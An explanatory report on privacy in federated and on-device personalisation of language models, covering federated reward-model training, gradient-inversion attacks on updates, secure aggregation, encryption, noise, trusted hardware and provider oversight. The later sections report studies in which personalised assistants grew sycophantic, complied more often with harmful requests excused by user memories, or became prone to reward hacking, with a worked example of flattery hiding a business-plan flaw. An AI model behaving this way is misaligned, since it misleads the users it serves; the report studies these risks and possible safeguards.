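Federated fine-tuning keeps people's comparisons, including the prompts, answers and choices, on their own devices and sends the provider only the changes that training makes to a model. But those changes depend on the comparisons, so the provider can sometimes reconstruct the original text from them.

### One training round with adapters

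Suppose a provider wants to train a shared reward model on preferences recorded on thousands of phones. Every phone holds the same base language model, and training changes only a LoRA adapter, the pair of thin matrices B and A. Each training round has four steps.

1. The server picks a few phones and sends them the current adapter.
2. Each phone trains the adapter on its own comparisons for a fixed number of steps.
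3. Each phone sends its trained adapter back to the server.
4. The server averages the adapters, usually giving more weight to phones with more data, and uses the result in the next round.

In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) simulated 500 rounds, with 5 or 10 devices in each and 30 training steps per device.

*SHE-LoRA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that averaging the B and A matrices separately gives a different result from averaging the products BA, which are the actual changes to the model. Suppose each matrix is a single number. One phone has B = 1 and A = 2, with a product of 2, and another has B = 3 and A = 4, with a product of 12. The average product is 7, but the averaged matrices are 2 and 3, with a product of 6. Separate averaging also requires every phone, even one with little memory, to use an adapter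 of the same rank.

Federated training guarantees that the data stay on the device, but not that the server learns nothing about them. Providers often conflate the two claims. In the earlier example of a user vector, a single update revealed that someone had chosen the shorter and more religious of two answers. An update to a language model's internal weights can also reveal the wording, because the gradient for a layer combines the internal representations of the tokens that passed through it.

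### Learning from users who disagree

Wu and colleagues' simpler method, FedBis, trains one selector for everybody. The selector, a language model with an adapter, reads a prompt and two answers and outputs "A" or "B". The server then generates pairs of answers, labels them with the selector, and tunes the main language model on those labels.

FedBiscuit, the second method, trains three or five selectors for groups of users with similar tastes. Every so often, each phone tests all the selectors on a few comparisons it has set aside and reports the losses. The server assigns each phone to a selector that fits it well, while keeping the groups equal in size. The server then labels new pairs of answers by a majority vote of the selectors.

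Grouping users had mixed results. Wu and colleagues used 53 annotators' comparisons of Reddit summaries and had an automatic judge compare the tuned model's summaries with human-written ones. Splitting users into three groups raised the model's win rate from 77% to 84% with a Gemma selector, but lowered it from 87% to 78% with a smaller Qwen selector. They suggest that disagreement mattered little in these data because the annotators had met occasionally to agree on standards. Even with grouping, FedBiscuit produces one language model for everyone, and a minority's preferences are overridden whenever most selectors vote against them.

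*Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts Variational Preference Learning, which infers a latent variable for each person, to preserve differences between users. With only a few comparisons on each phone, the inferred variables tend to become indistinguishable. The method counters this by using a weighted mixture of other people's inferred distributions as each phone's prior, and by adding a loss term that pulls each person's variable towards one of several well-separated points.

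They tested the method on simulated clients, half with comparisons about helpfulness and half with comparisons about harmlessness. With 100 clients and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, GPT-4o preferred the personalised answers to those of a fixed baseline 60% of the time for helpfulness and 92% for harmlessness. FedBiscuit scored 43% and 76%. In a smaller test, the method worked almost as well for new clients, whose variables it inferred without further training. But there were only two kinds of client, so each client's variable needed to encode little more than which kind the client was.

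The method keeps the comparisons local but shares a summary of each person's preferences. Each phone sends the server the mean and variance of its latent variable, 64 numbers in all. The server uses the means to sort people into groups and passes the means and variances on to other phones as part of their priors. The provider and some other participants therefore receive a preference profile of each person who takes part.

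### A shared starting point for personal models

Opposing tastes can also make a shared model easier to personalise. Suppose half of all users prefer humorous answers and half prefer serious ones. Every phone's update helps the model recognise humour, so averaging the updates strengthens that ability while the opposite preferences cancel out. The resulting model recognises humour but neither rewards nor penalises it, and each phone can then adapt the model to its owner's taste with a little local training.

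In *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) personalised a shared reward model for 40 simulated users in four equal groups. It predicted 50% of choices correctly before personalisation, no better than chance, and 92% after ten training steps on each user's own data.

The cancellation is less effective when some groups are larger than others. With groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5, the shared model learned the majority's preferences. After 200 rounds, the average reward gap on wrongly ranked pairs was 27, compared with 2.3 when the groups were equal. With ten local steps, accuracy was 62%. When the server drew phones evenly from the four groups, accuracy reached 92%. Ordinary federated training reached 91% after 400 rounds, so the imbalance mainly slowed learning.

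The FedGD method doesn't need the groups to be specified in advance. It finds them in the first half of the training rounds by checking which of several candidate models best fits each phone's data. It then trains a new reward model on phones drawn evenly from the groups. Finally, each phone personalises this model on its own data and sends nothing back.

Finding the groups reduces privacy because the server learns which group each person belongs to. In the simulation, it sorted all 40 users correctly by taste. Drawing evenly from the groups also makes members of a group of 5 take part about three times as often as members of a group of 15, so the server receives the most updates per person from those with the rarest preferences.

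### Accuracy compared with pooled and local training

Kim and colleagues also tested FedGD on 34 real annotators of Reddit summaries. The table shows how many held-out choices each approach predicted correctly after 240 training steps on each annotator's own data. "Local only" uses no one else's data. The other approaches start from a model trained on everyone's comparisons, either pooled on one server or left on separate devices.

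| Language model | Local only | Pooled | Ordinary federated | FedGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 54.6% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 61.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% | 70.3% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 67.7% | 66.4% | 71.5% | 72.4% |

Ordinary federated training was 4 to 8 percentage points more accurate than local training alone. FedGD added another 1 to 2 points, but that gain could be due to chance, because the test had only 50 comparisons per person. FedBiscuit's groups were a worse starting point, with 57.1% accuracy for the smallest model.

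Federated training was also more accurate than pooled training, but this doesn't show that keeping data on separate devices improves accuracy. A provider with all the data could do the same thing as the phones by training on each person's comparisons separately and averaging the results. The pooled model also ignored who had made each choice. A fairer comparison would use a centralised model that fits a vector for each user, as LoRe does, but the study didn't include one. When the researchers trained a separate centralised model for each true group of simulated users, it was as accurate after ten local steps as ordinary federated training.

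These annotators also supplied about 4,250 comparisons each on average. An ordinary user who answers 20 questions to set up an assistant provides less than 1% of that, so the local training that worked here might overfit.

### What a server can recover from updates

A gradient inversion attack reconstructs training text from an update. Its success depends on how much text the update combines, whether the device added noise, and how the server behaves. An honest-but-curious server follows the training procedure but analyses everything it receives. A malicious server also alters the model it sends to devices so that their updates reveal more about the training text.

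An honest-but-curious server can recover long texts nearly word for word. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) tested an attack in which the server received one gradient, calculated with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model and averaged over a batch of film reviews. The reconstructions had a ROUGE-1 word-overlap score of 99.5 out of 100 for a single review and 88.4 for a batch of eight. The attack recovered some meaningful text even from batches of 128. Longer training on the device offered little protection, as the score was still 95.3 after ten passes over the data with the smaller GPT-2 model and short film reviews.

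A little noise may not stop such attacks either. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) attacked a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 16-token passages. With noise of standard deviation 0.001 added to every entry of the gradient, they recovered a single passage with a score of 71.1. Noise about ten times as large had hardly affected the accuracy of a model trained on quiz questions, so a developer could add noise that doesn't harm training and still expose the text. They describe this setting as defended by differential privacy, but they added noise without the gradient limits and accounting needed to calculate epsilon.

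Both attacks used gradients for the model's full weight matrices. A LoRA update contains far fewer numbers, which makes reconstruction harder for an honest server. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) reports that an earlier attack exploiting similar structure works on LoRA only if the batch has no more tokens than the adapter's rank, which is typically between 1 and 64. A preference record with a prompt and two answers usually has more tokens than that.

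A malicious server can get around this limit. Sami and colleagues assumed the server could tamper with both the base model and the adapter before sending them out. With an adapter of rank 4, they recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly, and they recovered about half of the tokens from batches of 64 texts. The tampering ruins the model's accuracy, but the attack needs only one round, so the server may have the text before anyone notices. Phones could prevent the attack by checking that the model they received is the one independent reviewers examined.

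| Attack | Server | Update | Text combined in it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOMP | Honest but curious | Full weights | 1 film review | ROUGE-1 of 99.5 |
| SOMP | Honest but curious | Full weights | 8 film reviews | ROUGE-1 of 88.4 |
| TIGER | Honest but curious | Full weights | 8 short passages | ROUGE-1 of 92.2 |
| TIGER | Honest but curious | Full weights, noise of 0.001 | 1 short passage | ROUGE-1 of 71.1 |
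| TIGER | Honest but curious | Full weights, noise of 0.001 | 8 short passages | ROUGE-1 of 19.4 |
| MineGrad | Malicious | LoRA | 8 short texts | 98% to 100% of tokens |
| MineGrad | Malicious | LoRA | 64 short texts | 42% to 52% of tokens |

These experiments are strong evidence that updates can reveal text. However, none of them attacked a reward model trained on comparisons, and they don't show how much a server could recover from a typical round of federated preference learning.

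### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of many updates without seeing any individual one. Each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three phones have the updates 4, 7 and 1. Phones 1 and 2 share the number 50, phones 2 and 3 share 30, and phones 1 and 3 share 20. They send

- phone 1: 4 + 50 − 20 = 34
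- phone 2: 7 − 50 + 30 = −13
- phone 3: 1 − 30 + 20 = −9

The total is 12, the same as 4 + 7 + 1. In practice, the random numbers come from such a large range that each message looks like noise.

The main drawback of secure aggregation is extra communication, some of it needed to remove the leftover random numbers when a phone loses its connection. In the protocol that Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published in 2017, phones sent 1.73 to 1.98 times as much data as they would have without protection. The provider also can't inspect individual updates for errors or sabotage.

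The sum of the updates can still reveal text. If eight phones each take one training step on 16 examples, their average update is the same as one from a batch of 128, and SOMP still recovered some text from batches of that size. The server wouldn't know which phone the text came from, but the text itself might identify its author. A malicious server could also group one real phone with fake phones it controls, then subtract the fake phones' updates from the total to get the real person's update.

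Secure aggregation also works poorly with methods that sort users by taste. In the summary experiments, FedBiscuit used five phones per round and up to five selectors. Since the server needs a separate total for each selector, many totals would contain only one phone's update, revealing it to the server. Koo and colleagues' method needs each person's latent mean, so hiding the adapter updates wouldn't protect the most personal numbers it sends.

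### Encrypting part of an update

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Encrypting a whole adapter this way takes a lot of computation and produces large files, so SHE-LoRA encrypts only some columns of the A matrix. Each phone estimates which columns matter most to the model's output and proposes as many of them for encryption as its resources allow. The server then uses these proposals to choose a common set of columns to encrypt.

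Liu and colleagues report that this reduced the reconstruction scores of existing attacks to zero for batches of eight or more, with accuracy similar to unprotected training. Compared with their baseline, it cut communication overhead by up to 95% and encryption overhead by more than 99%.

The unencrypted columns remain visible to the server. SHE-LoRA encrypts the columns most important to the model, on the assumption that their weights also reveal the most. That seems reasonable for attacks that reconstruct text, but a column that matters little to the model overall could still reflect one person's unusual preference. All phones share a single decryption key, so one dishonest participant could expose everyone's encrypted columns by giving it to the server. SHE-LoRA assumes that no participant does this and that the server follows the protocol.

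### Adding noise to updates

Noise is the only one of these three protections that can also limit what the finished model reveals, provided that the developer limits the size of each update and keeps track of the privacy budget. The cost is accuracy. LoRA can make this worse because it multiplies two noisy matrices together:

(B + N₁)(A + N₂) = BA + BN₂ + N₁A + N₁N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are the noise. The product contains three error terms, and two of them grow with the adapter's own weights.

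The same amount of noise can be adequate in one system and nearly useless in another, so a failed attack doesn't show that a given amount is enough. With noise of 0.0001, SOMP's score for a single text fell to 26.7 on GPT-2, while TIGER's was 94.1 on the Gemma model. The models and texts differed, so these scores can't be used to rank the attacks.

Secure aggregation reduces the accuracy lost to noise. Suppose protection requires noise of size 1 in whatever the server sees. If the server sees each of 1,000 updates separately, every phone has to add that much, and the noise in the total grows to √1,000, or about 32. If the server sees only the total, each phone can add noise of about 1/32, and the total contains noise of about 1. This works only if most phones add their share.

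### Google's keyboard models

The main deployment of federated training with differential privacy is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which uses small language models to predict and correct what people type. In February 2024, Google reported that it had launched more than 30 of these models with epsilon values between 0.994 and 13.69. The guarantee covers everything a user contributed to training. An observer's odds about a person can change by a factor of at most 2.7 at the lowest epsilon and about 880,000 at the highest.

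These guarantees don't necessarily cover what the server sees during training. In Google's 2023 account of more than 20 Gboard models, only two also used secure aggregation. For the others, users had to trust the server to handle their individual updates properly.

According to Google, all of Gboard's production language models trained on user data had differential privacy guarantees by July 2025. The company had also begun pretraining the keyboard models on text generated by larger language models before training them on people's phones. That year, it introduced a separate system that uses protected server hardware to find words missing from the keyboard's vocabulary.

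Gboard users with the same language and region generally share a model, so the models learn how large groups of people type rather than what one person prefers. Gboard is therefore good evidence that a company can train shared components privately at commercial scale, but it doesn't show how well a system can learn one person's tastes from 20 comparisons.

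## Adapting the model on the user's device or in protected hardware

On-device adaptation fits a model to a person on that person's own hardware and sends nothing out. In on-device inference, by contrast, a phone runs a language model locally, but everyone's copy has the same weights. In federated training, phones send the server updates that can expose users' text. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* that the models on today's phones don't learn from their users, so personalisation is limited to what the phone puts in the prompt.

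Local fitting protects the user whose device does it, but the people whose data trained the shared features or other common parts still need the safeguards described above.

### Training an adapter on the phone

Training takes more memory than answering because the phone must keep intermediate results until it has calculated how to change the weights. Besides LoRA, two techniques reduce the memory needed. Quantisation stores the fixed model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16, and gradient checkpointing discards most intermediate results and recalculates them when needed. With all three, Geyko and colleagues trained adapters for a 3-billion-parameter model on an iPhone 17 Pro, using up to 4.1 GB. Without checkpointing, iOS shut the app down when a training example reached 512 tokens.

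Training on a history of 405 product reviews took 1.74 hours on battery power and used 47% of a charge. A history of 987 reviews drained a full battery when training was 55% complete. The phone slowed to about half its initial speed as it heated up, and pausing to let it cool didn't save time. The app also had to stay open with the screen on, because iOS blocked background access to the graphics processor.

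A preference questionnaire would need much less training. Suppose a person makes 20 comparisons of about 1,000 tokens each, and the phone trains on them three times. At the measured rates of 0.011 seconds and 0.04 joules per token, training would take about 11 minutes and use about 4% of a battery charge. This estimate assumes that comparisons take the same time and energy per token as the reviews did.

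The researchers trained film-tagging adapters on the phone for 100 people, starting from a model that had already learned the task from other people's records. The median training time was 3 minutes. Accuracy over all test questions rose from 36.6% to 48.6%, within a percentage point of the accuracy of adapters trained on a server. But the average gain per person was only 2.7 points. The eight people with at least 100 records gained 17 points on average, while people with shorter histories gained between 0 and 4. Personal adapters made little difference on six other tasks, tested only on a server.

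Phones can also train models on their neural processing unit, a chip designed for running models. In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this on two Android phones with 16 GB of memory. A nightly update of a 4-billion-parameter model took about eight hours with an external cooler attached. Without the cooler, one phone trained at 27 tokens per second, and at that rate the same update would take about 15 hours.

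In *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices*, Song and Tang (2025) of Apple instead reduced the memory used in training by loading each part of the model only when a calculation needed it. An iPhone 15 Pro Max could then train models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters in 0.3 to 1.0 GB of memory. Song and Tang timed only single steps on the phone and measured quality on a server. At 29 seconds per step, the largest model would take about eight hours to complete the 1,000 steps used in the quality test.

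Computers have more memory than phones. In *LOCAL*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for models with about 7 billion parameters on a single 24 GB graphics card. Their system trained between the user's requests so that the model could keep answering them.

### Generating an adapter without training

In the hypernetwork that Augenstein and colleagues presented in September 2026, the phone's own language model condenses up to eight examples of the user's writing into a vector, which a set of small networks then converts into the adapter's weights. For a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, the smallest version adds 14 million parameters, or about 28 MB at 16 bits each. The phone can delete these added parameters once it has the adapter, which takes up about 1.3 MB.

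On Amazon reviews, the generated adapters scored 34.1 for word overlap with what the user had written. A single adapter shared by all users scored 33.1, and separate adapters trained on the same eight examples scored 33.3. The gain was small, but 77% of users did better with a generated adapter than with the shared one. When the researchers generated each person's adapter from someone else's examples, the score fell to 31.9, so the adapters contained personal information. The researchers did not time the process on a phone.

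The hypernetwork learns from other users and works best for people who resemble them. Augenstein and colleagues expect it to work poorly for someone with very unusual traits, and think little besides training on that person's own data would help. They also recommend training the hypernetwork on real users' data, but leave applying differential privacy during that training to future work.

### Keeping preferences as text

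A phone can also look up the user's preferences when writing a prompt, without changing the model's weights. *From Volume to Value* (Lee, Kim and Gong, 2026) introduced a system called EPIC that does this in four steps.

1. EPIC starts with a list of the person's preferences, written as sentences. It compares each new document or conversation with the list and discards those that are unrelated.
2. A language model checks the remaining items and writes a short instruction on how to use each one for this person.
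3. The phone stores the item, the instruction and the preference.
4. When the user asks a question, EPIC finds the closest preference, uses it to adjust the search, and adds the best-matching items to the prompt.

EPIC's store took up between 0.3 and 4.5 MB in four tests, compared with 59 to 142 MB for keeping everything. On a Galaxy Z Flip 6, a search took 5 milliseconds and adding an item took a quarter of a second on average. In a test of recommendations with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 54% of answers respected the user's preference, compared with 41% when the system searched an unfiltered store. A language model judged the answers, and the preferences were artificial. EPIC assumes the preferences are known, so another program has to collect them or infer them from the user's conversations.

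Text is easy for its owner to check, correct or delete, but just as easy for a thief to read. A thief would need the shared features and some analysis to interpret a user vector. A phone can combine the two approaches. Geyko and colleagues added retrieved records to the prompts of a model that had learned the task from many users, and its scores improved on all seven tasks.

### Fitting only a user vector

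Fitting a user vector takes far less computation than training an adapter. With 20 comparisons and five shared features, one pass of logistic regression needs about 200 multiplications. Even 1,000 passes would take a phone about a millisecond or less, and the resulting vector of five numbers fits in 20 bytes.

Calculating the features of the 40 answers takes longer. Suppose the features come from a 3-billion-parameter model and each answer with its prompt has 500 tokens, so the model must read 20,000 tokens once. Geyko and colleagues' phone trained at 166 tokens per second before it heated up, and reading the text took about a third of the training time, so this step would take roughly 40 seconds. If every user answers the same questionnaire, the provider can calculate the features in advance and send them with the questions, so the phone only has to run the regression.

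| Method | What the phone keeps about the person | Memory or storage | Time on a phone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter training (Geyko and colleagues) | Adapter weights | Up to 4.1 GB during training | Median of 3 minutes for film tags; 1.74 hours for 405 reviews | Film-tagging accuracy rose from 36.6% to 48.6% |
| Hypernetwork (Augenstein and colleagues) | Adapter weights | About 28 MB extra while generating | Not measured | Word overlap rose from 33.1 to 34.1 |
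| EPIC (Lee and colleagues) | Preferences and related items as text | 0.3 to 4.5 MB | 5 milliseconds per search | Answers respecting preferences rose from 41% to 54% |
| User vector | A few numbers | About 20 bytes | About 40 seconds, estimated | Not tested on a phone |

The results come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The vector needs the fewest resources of the options for a per-user reward model, but using it still takes computation on the phone. If the phone generates four candidate answers and picks the one with the highest reward, it does about four times the usual computation.

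### What phones can run in 2026

Apple introduced two language models for its devices in 2026. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, but it keeps them in flash storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. It runs only on Apple's most capable chips. A larger model on servers handles the most demanding uses, such as complex reasoning and operating other software.

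It is hard to say how much quality a user loses by running a model on a phone instead of a server. Apple's evaluators preferred AFM 3 Core's text answers to those of its 2025 predecessor on 45.6% of prompts and the predecessor's on 23.3%, but Apple published no such comparison between its phone and server models. In PRISM-X, individual tuning added only 1.5 rating points to pooled tuning, so a personalised small model could easily be less useful than a large model that is the same for everyone.

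To avoid this choice, a server could write several general answers and the phone could pick one using a private user vector. The server would never need the vector, but it would still see the prompt, and the user's next message might show which answer the phone had picked.

Nothing in Apple's announcement indicates that it fits weights to individual users. The adapters it describes are for particular features, such as photo editing. Apple says it does not use people's private data or their interactions to train its foundation models, but that statement doesn't cover a separate adapter trained on one person's phone. Song and Tang's paper was discussed at a privacy workshop that Apple (2026) hosted, which shows interest in local training but not that any product uses it.

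### Servers designed to keep their operator out

A provider can run a larger model without seeing users' data if the server's hardware isolates the program and blocks the machine's owner from reading its memory. Before sending anything, the phone gets a fingerprint of the server's software, signed with a key built into the hardware. It checks the fingerprint against a public list of approved versions and encrypts the request so that only that server can read it. Outside researchers can inspect the published software for code that would store or leak data.

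Apple's version is Private Cloud Compute, where Apple runs all of its server models. Apple says the system never stores user data or shares it with anyone, including Apple. In 2026 the company extended it to NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres and says the same guarantees apply there.

Instead of trusting the operator's promise not to look, users of such a system have to trust that the chip maker designed the isolation correctly and kept its signing keys secret. They also have to trust that nobody with physical access to the server can read its memory, that the published code has no serious flaws, and that the phone really checks the fingerprint, even though the operator may have written the phone's software. If the operator moves the servers into another company's data centre, users also have to trust that company's staff and the security of its buildings.

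A server that stores nothing can't keep a user's preferences between requests, so the phone would have to send the user vector or adapter each time. This is trivial for a few numbers and slower for several megabytes. Protected servers can also train shared parts of the model, as Augenstein and colleagues propose for their hypernetwork. The finished model could still reveal something about the people whose data it was trained on, because the hardware hides only the training computation.

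### Training on encrypted shares

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust hardware. Secure multi-party computation splits each number into random-looking shares, such as 7 into 52 and −45, and two parties calculate with one share each. Neither party can recover the number from its own share.

*VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined protocols for a provider that trains its own private adapter on a customer's private examples. Three earlier protocols hid the examples from the provider but showed the customer some intermediate results, either the model's internal numbers for the examples or its scores for each possible label. The researchers trained a copy of the adapter to reproduce those results. With the internal numbers from a single batch of 32 film reviews, the copy gave the same label as the provider's adapter on 99.2% of test reviews. With only the scores, it matched on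 about 94%.

The second figure is weaker evidence of a leak than it seems, because on the three easier tasks a model that the customer trained alone agreed with the provider's adapter on up to 92.2% of test items. The evidence is clearer on the hardest task, where the copies agreed with the adapter on 83% to 93% of items and the customer's own model did so on at most 72%.

VeilTune hides all the intermediate results. Training on 32 short film reviews took 2.5 hours over a fast local network, and each party exchanged 3.9 terabytes of data. Over a slower connection, typical of distant sites, it took 27.7 hours. This much time and data is impractical for a phone, even though the model was much smaller than those behind current chatbots.

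VeilTune also protects the wrong party for personalisation, because the provider receives the finished adapter. If one user's choices trained it, the provider would hold that user's preference profile without having seen the choices themselves. A different protocol could give the adapter to the user, but the attack shows that such a protocol would also have to hide the intermediate results from the provider.

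### What stays exposed on the device

Local storage doesn't protect a person from someone who can unlock the phone. A partner or border officer could read EPIC's sentences directly. An expert could extract the user vector and interpret it using the shared features, which are stored on the same phone. On a shared family tablet, one person's preferences can also shape the answers the others get.

Backups can undo the protection without anyone noticing. If a phone copies its adapter to a cloud account and the provider holds the encryption key, the provider can read the profile. The same applies when a phone and a laptop synchronise their user vectors through a server. End-to-end encryption prevents this because only the person's own devices hold the key, but someone who loses all their devices may also lose the profile.

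Deleting the original comparisons after fitting the user vector would leave less for a thief to find. But the vector works only with the features it was fitted to, so when the provider replaces those features, the phone needs the old comparisons to fit a new vector. Without them, the person has to answer the questions again.

On-device adaptation also doesn't stop personalised answers from revealing sensitive traits when the user sends them to other people. Usage statistics that the phone reports to the provider can leak private information too.

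### Deleting one person's part

Removing a person's influence from shared weights usually requires retraining the model. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) avoids this by never training shared weights on user data. Each person has a folder of 2 to 5 MB that holds a small adapter and two sets of numbers. One set influences which shared, subject-specific adapters the model uses, and the other adjusts the model's style. Deleting the folder removes the person from the system.

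Schneider and colleagues checked this with four artificial users. They generated answers without loading a user's folder and compared the word frequencies with those of stored answers from the unpersonalised model. The difference was within twice the estimated noise, the limit for passing, in 82% of cases for one model and 89% for the other. They attribute the failures to the randomness of generated text, which is plausible because the shared weights had never changed. Raising the limit to three times the estimated noise increased the pass rates to 97% and 99%.

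Testing the model's answers cannot show that every copy of the folder is gone. Schneider and colleagues warn that anyone who steals a folder could load it onto their own copy of an open model, and they recommend encryption, access controls and limits on how long providers keep the data. A forgotten backup could be stolen and used in the same way. The provider must also delete the original comparisons, since it could use them to fit the same adapter again.

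Per-user reward models already have a separable part, the user vector. If a user joined after the developer froze the shared features, deleting their vector, their comparisons and all backups removes everything. But if their choices helped train the features, some of their influence remains until the developer retrains the features.

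## What the provider can still oversee

When a phone fits a user vector and sends nothing out, the provider can't see the person's preferences. It also can't see whether the personalised model has begun to behave badly. Provider oversight consists of four abilities:

- examining one person's reward model, for example by scoring test answers with it;
- testing how personalised models behave across many users, including people with unusual tastes;
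- noticing harm while people are using the system;
- correcting a model, for one person or for everyone, or withdrawing it.

A safeguard can remove some of these abilities and leave others. For instance, secure aggregation stops the provider from examining one person's update, but the provider can still withdraw the shared model.

### How personalisation can weaken safety

Dong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on reward models. They started with a model already trained to rank safe answers and sound reasoning highly, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each user's choices. On two datasets of simulated users, the copies became much better at predicting those choices, but their scores on tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. On Reddit summaries, where personalisation had little to add, the scores barely changed. These tests measured how reward models ranked answers,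 so they don't show how often a chatbot guided by one would write something harmful. A user vector applied to frozen features can also change much less than a retrained copy, so its scores may fall less.

More evidence comes from assistants that store memories about the user as text and add them to the prompt. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) introduced PS-Bench, a benchmark for these assistants. They loaded the everyday chat histories of ten invented people into five memory systems, each running on five language models, and then sent harmful requests. An automatic judge counted how often the assistants complied.

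Adding memories raised that rate by between 15.8% (from 23.1% to 26.8% of requests, with GPT-4o-mini) and 243.7% (from 9.0% to 30.9%, with DeepSeek-V3.2). The memories themselves were harmless, but they raised the rate most when they matched the subject of the request, such as memories of money trouble and a request about financial crime. The model apparently treated these memories as an innocent explanation for the request.

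Personal context can also make a model sycophantic. In their study of students' chat histories, Jain and colleagues asked five models for advice on personal conflicts and had another model check whether the answers ever said the user was in the wrong. When the prompt included a memory profile of the student, excessive agreement rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but didn't change significantly for GPT 5.1. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even after a synthetic conversation unrelated to the user, which suggests that long conversations alone can have this effect.

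*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* introduced a test suite called PRISK and ran it on 13 models. With user profiles and memories in the prompt, the models' performance scores fell by an average of 61.7% on sycophancy, 45.9% on mentioning personal facts where they don't belong, and 41.7% on narrowing answers to what the user already prefers. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, found that personalised models also sometimes gave factually wrong answers that fitted the user's history.

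These results only partly apply to reward models. A user vector contains no biographical details that could make a harmful request seem justified, so the PS-Bench figures are weak evidence of how a reward model would behave. The findings on sycophancy are more relevant, because a reward model learns from people's choices and people often choose answers that agree with them. In PRISM-X, training on people's ratings made the models more sycophantic even with no personal facts in the prompt. Cai and colleagues, whose own method enforces no safety limits, say that a reward model fitted to very little feedback is especially prone to reward hacking, in which a system finds answers that score highly but aren't what the person wants.

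### The argument that privacy costs oversight

The argument has three premises: a provider must detect harm before correcting it, detecting harm requires data about individuals, and privacy safeguards withhold that data. If all three are true, every effective safeguard makes harm harder to correct.

Suppose a user vector has two weights, one for candour about mistakes and one for praise, and starts at (1.0, 0.2). The person shows the assistant a business plan with a serious flaw. Answer A explains the flaw and has the features (1, 0), while answer B praises the plan and has the features (0, 1). A's reward is 0.8 higher, so the system picks A. Over the next few months the person keeps choosing complimentary answers, and the vector drifts to (0.4, 1.6). For the same plan, B's reward is now 1.2 higher, so the system picks B and the person isn't told about the flaw.

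Persistent flattery can do damage, even though every update followed the person's own choices and a taste for encouragement is harmless in most conversations. Jain and colleagues cite a ChatGPT user who, over 300 hours of conversation, became convinced that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero.

The claim that detecting harm requires individual data is the easiest of the three to challenge, because a provider can rule out some harms in advance, check for others on the phone, and learn about common ones from statistics.

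### Limits set in advance

The provider could restrict every user's vector, for example by keeping the weight on candour between 0.5 and 1.5 and the weight on praise between 0 and 0.4. The least favourable vector for answer A is then (0.5, 0.4), and A still scores 0.1 higher, so no permitted vector can make the admiring answer score higher in this pair. Limiting the weight on praise alone wouldn't achieve this, because the weight on candour could fall to zero.

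The reward gap between two answers is a weighted sum, so it is lowest when each weight is at one end of its range. With five features, there are only 2⁵ = 32 such combinations, so a provider can check a pair of answers for every possible user without knowing anything about a real one. This is a strong reason to prefer short user vectors to adapters, whose millions of weights affect the output in ways that don't allow this shortcut.

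The test works only for the pairs the provider thinks to check. A limit on a weight is meaningful only if the provider has fixed the features and audited what each one measures, because mixing or rescaling the features can change the weights without changing the rewards. Limits also reduce personalization most for people with unusual tastes, who are the most likely to reach them.

A second kind of limit keeps safety separate from personalisation. Suppose the system restricts the personal reward to between −2 and 2, then subtracts 5 if a separate safety model flags the answer. A flagged answer scores at most −3 and an unflagged one at least −2, so no user vector can make a flagged answer score above an unflagged one. Cai and colleagues suggest combining personal rewards with a shared safety model in this general way.

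An ordinary pooled reward model is a poor source for the safety score because it can impose the majority's tastes on everyone. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) examined this with sequences of actions instead of chatbot answers. When all users preferred safe behaviour, a pooled model learned to prefer it too. But when most users favoured one target and supplied ten times as much data as the others, the model also gave extra reward to behaviour that merely suited the majority.

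Where the limits should lie is a political question as well as a technical one. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the problem that a few developers and researchers usually decide how models behave for hundreds of millions of people. An earlier version, *Personalisation within bounds*, proposed a three-tier policy framework in which users adapt a model to themselves within limits set by organisations and by national or international authorities. Gârbacea likewise argues that universal safety constraints can make the risks of manipulation and filter bubbles manageable.

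Flattery is hard to prevent with any of these limits, because a flattering answer usually contains nothing that a safety model would flag and may become harmful only through repetition.

### Checks on the device

A phone can check whether its user's reward model has drifted towards flattery without reporting the result to the provider. The provider could send every phone 200 pairs of answers, each with one honest and one flattering answer, with their features already calculated. Scoring them with a five-number user vector takes about 1,000 multiplications. If the share of pairs in which the honest answer scores higher has fallen from 90% to 40%, the phone can warn the user or move the vector back towards its starting point.

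Checks can also run while the assistant is answering. Guo and colleagues added a step that checks whether personal memories are making a harmful request look acceptable. This reduced the harm and largely preserved the benefits of personalisation. A phone could run a similar check, but each answer would require more computation.

But a check finds only the problems its designers expected, and a person who enjoys flattery may dismiss the warning. The provider also doesn't learn how often the check gives a warning or whether the remedy works, so it can't improve either without some information from users.

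### Clio and what its summaries can leak

Statistics about many users can provide that information. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns in conversations with its Claude models without having staff read them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes four points at which the system protects privacy.

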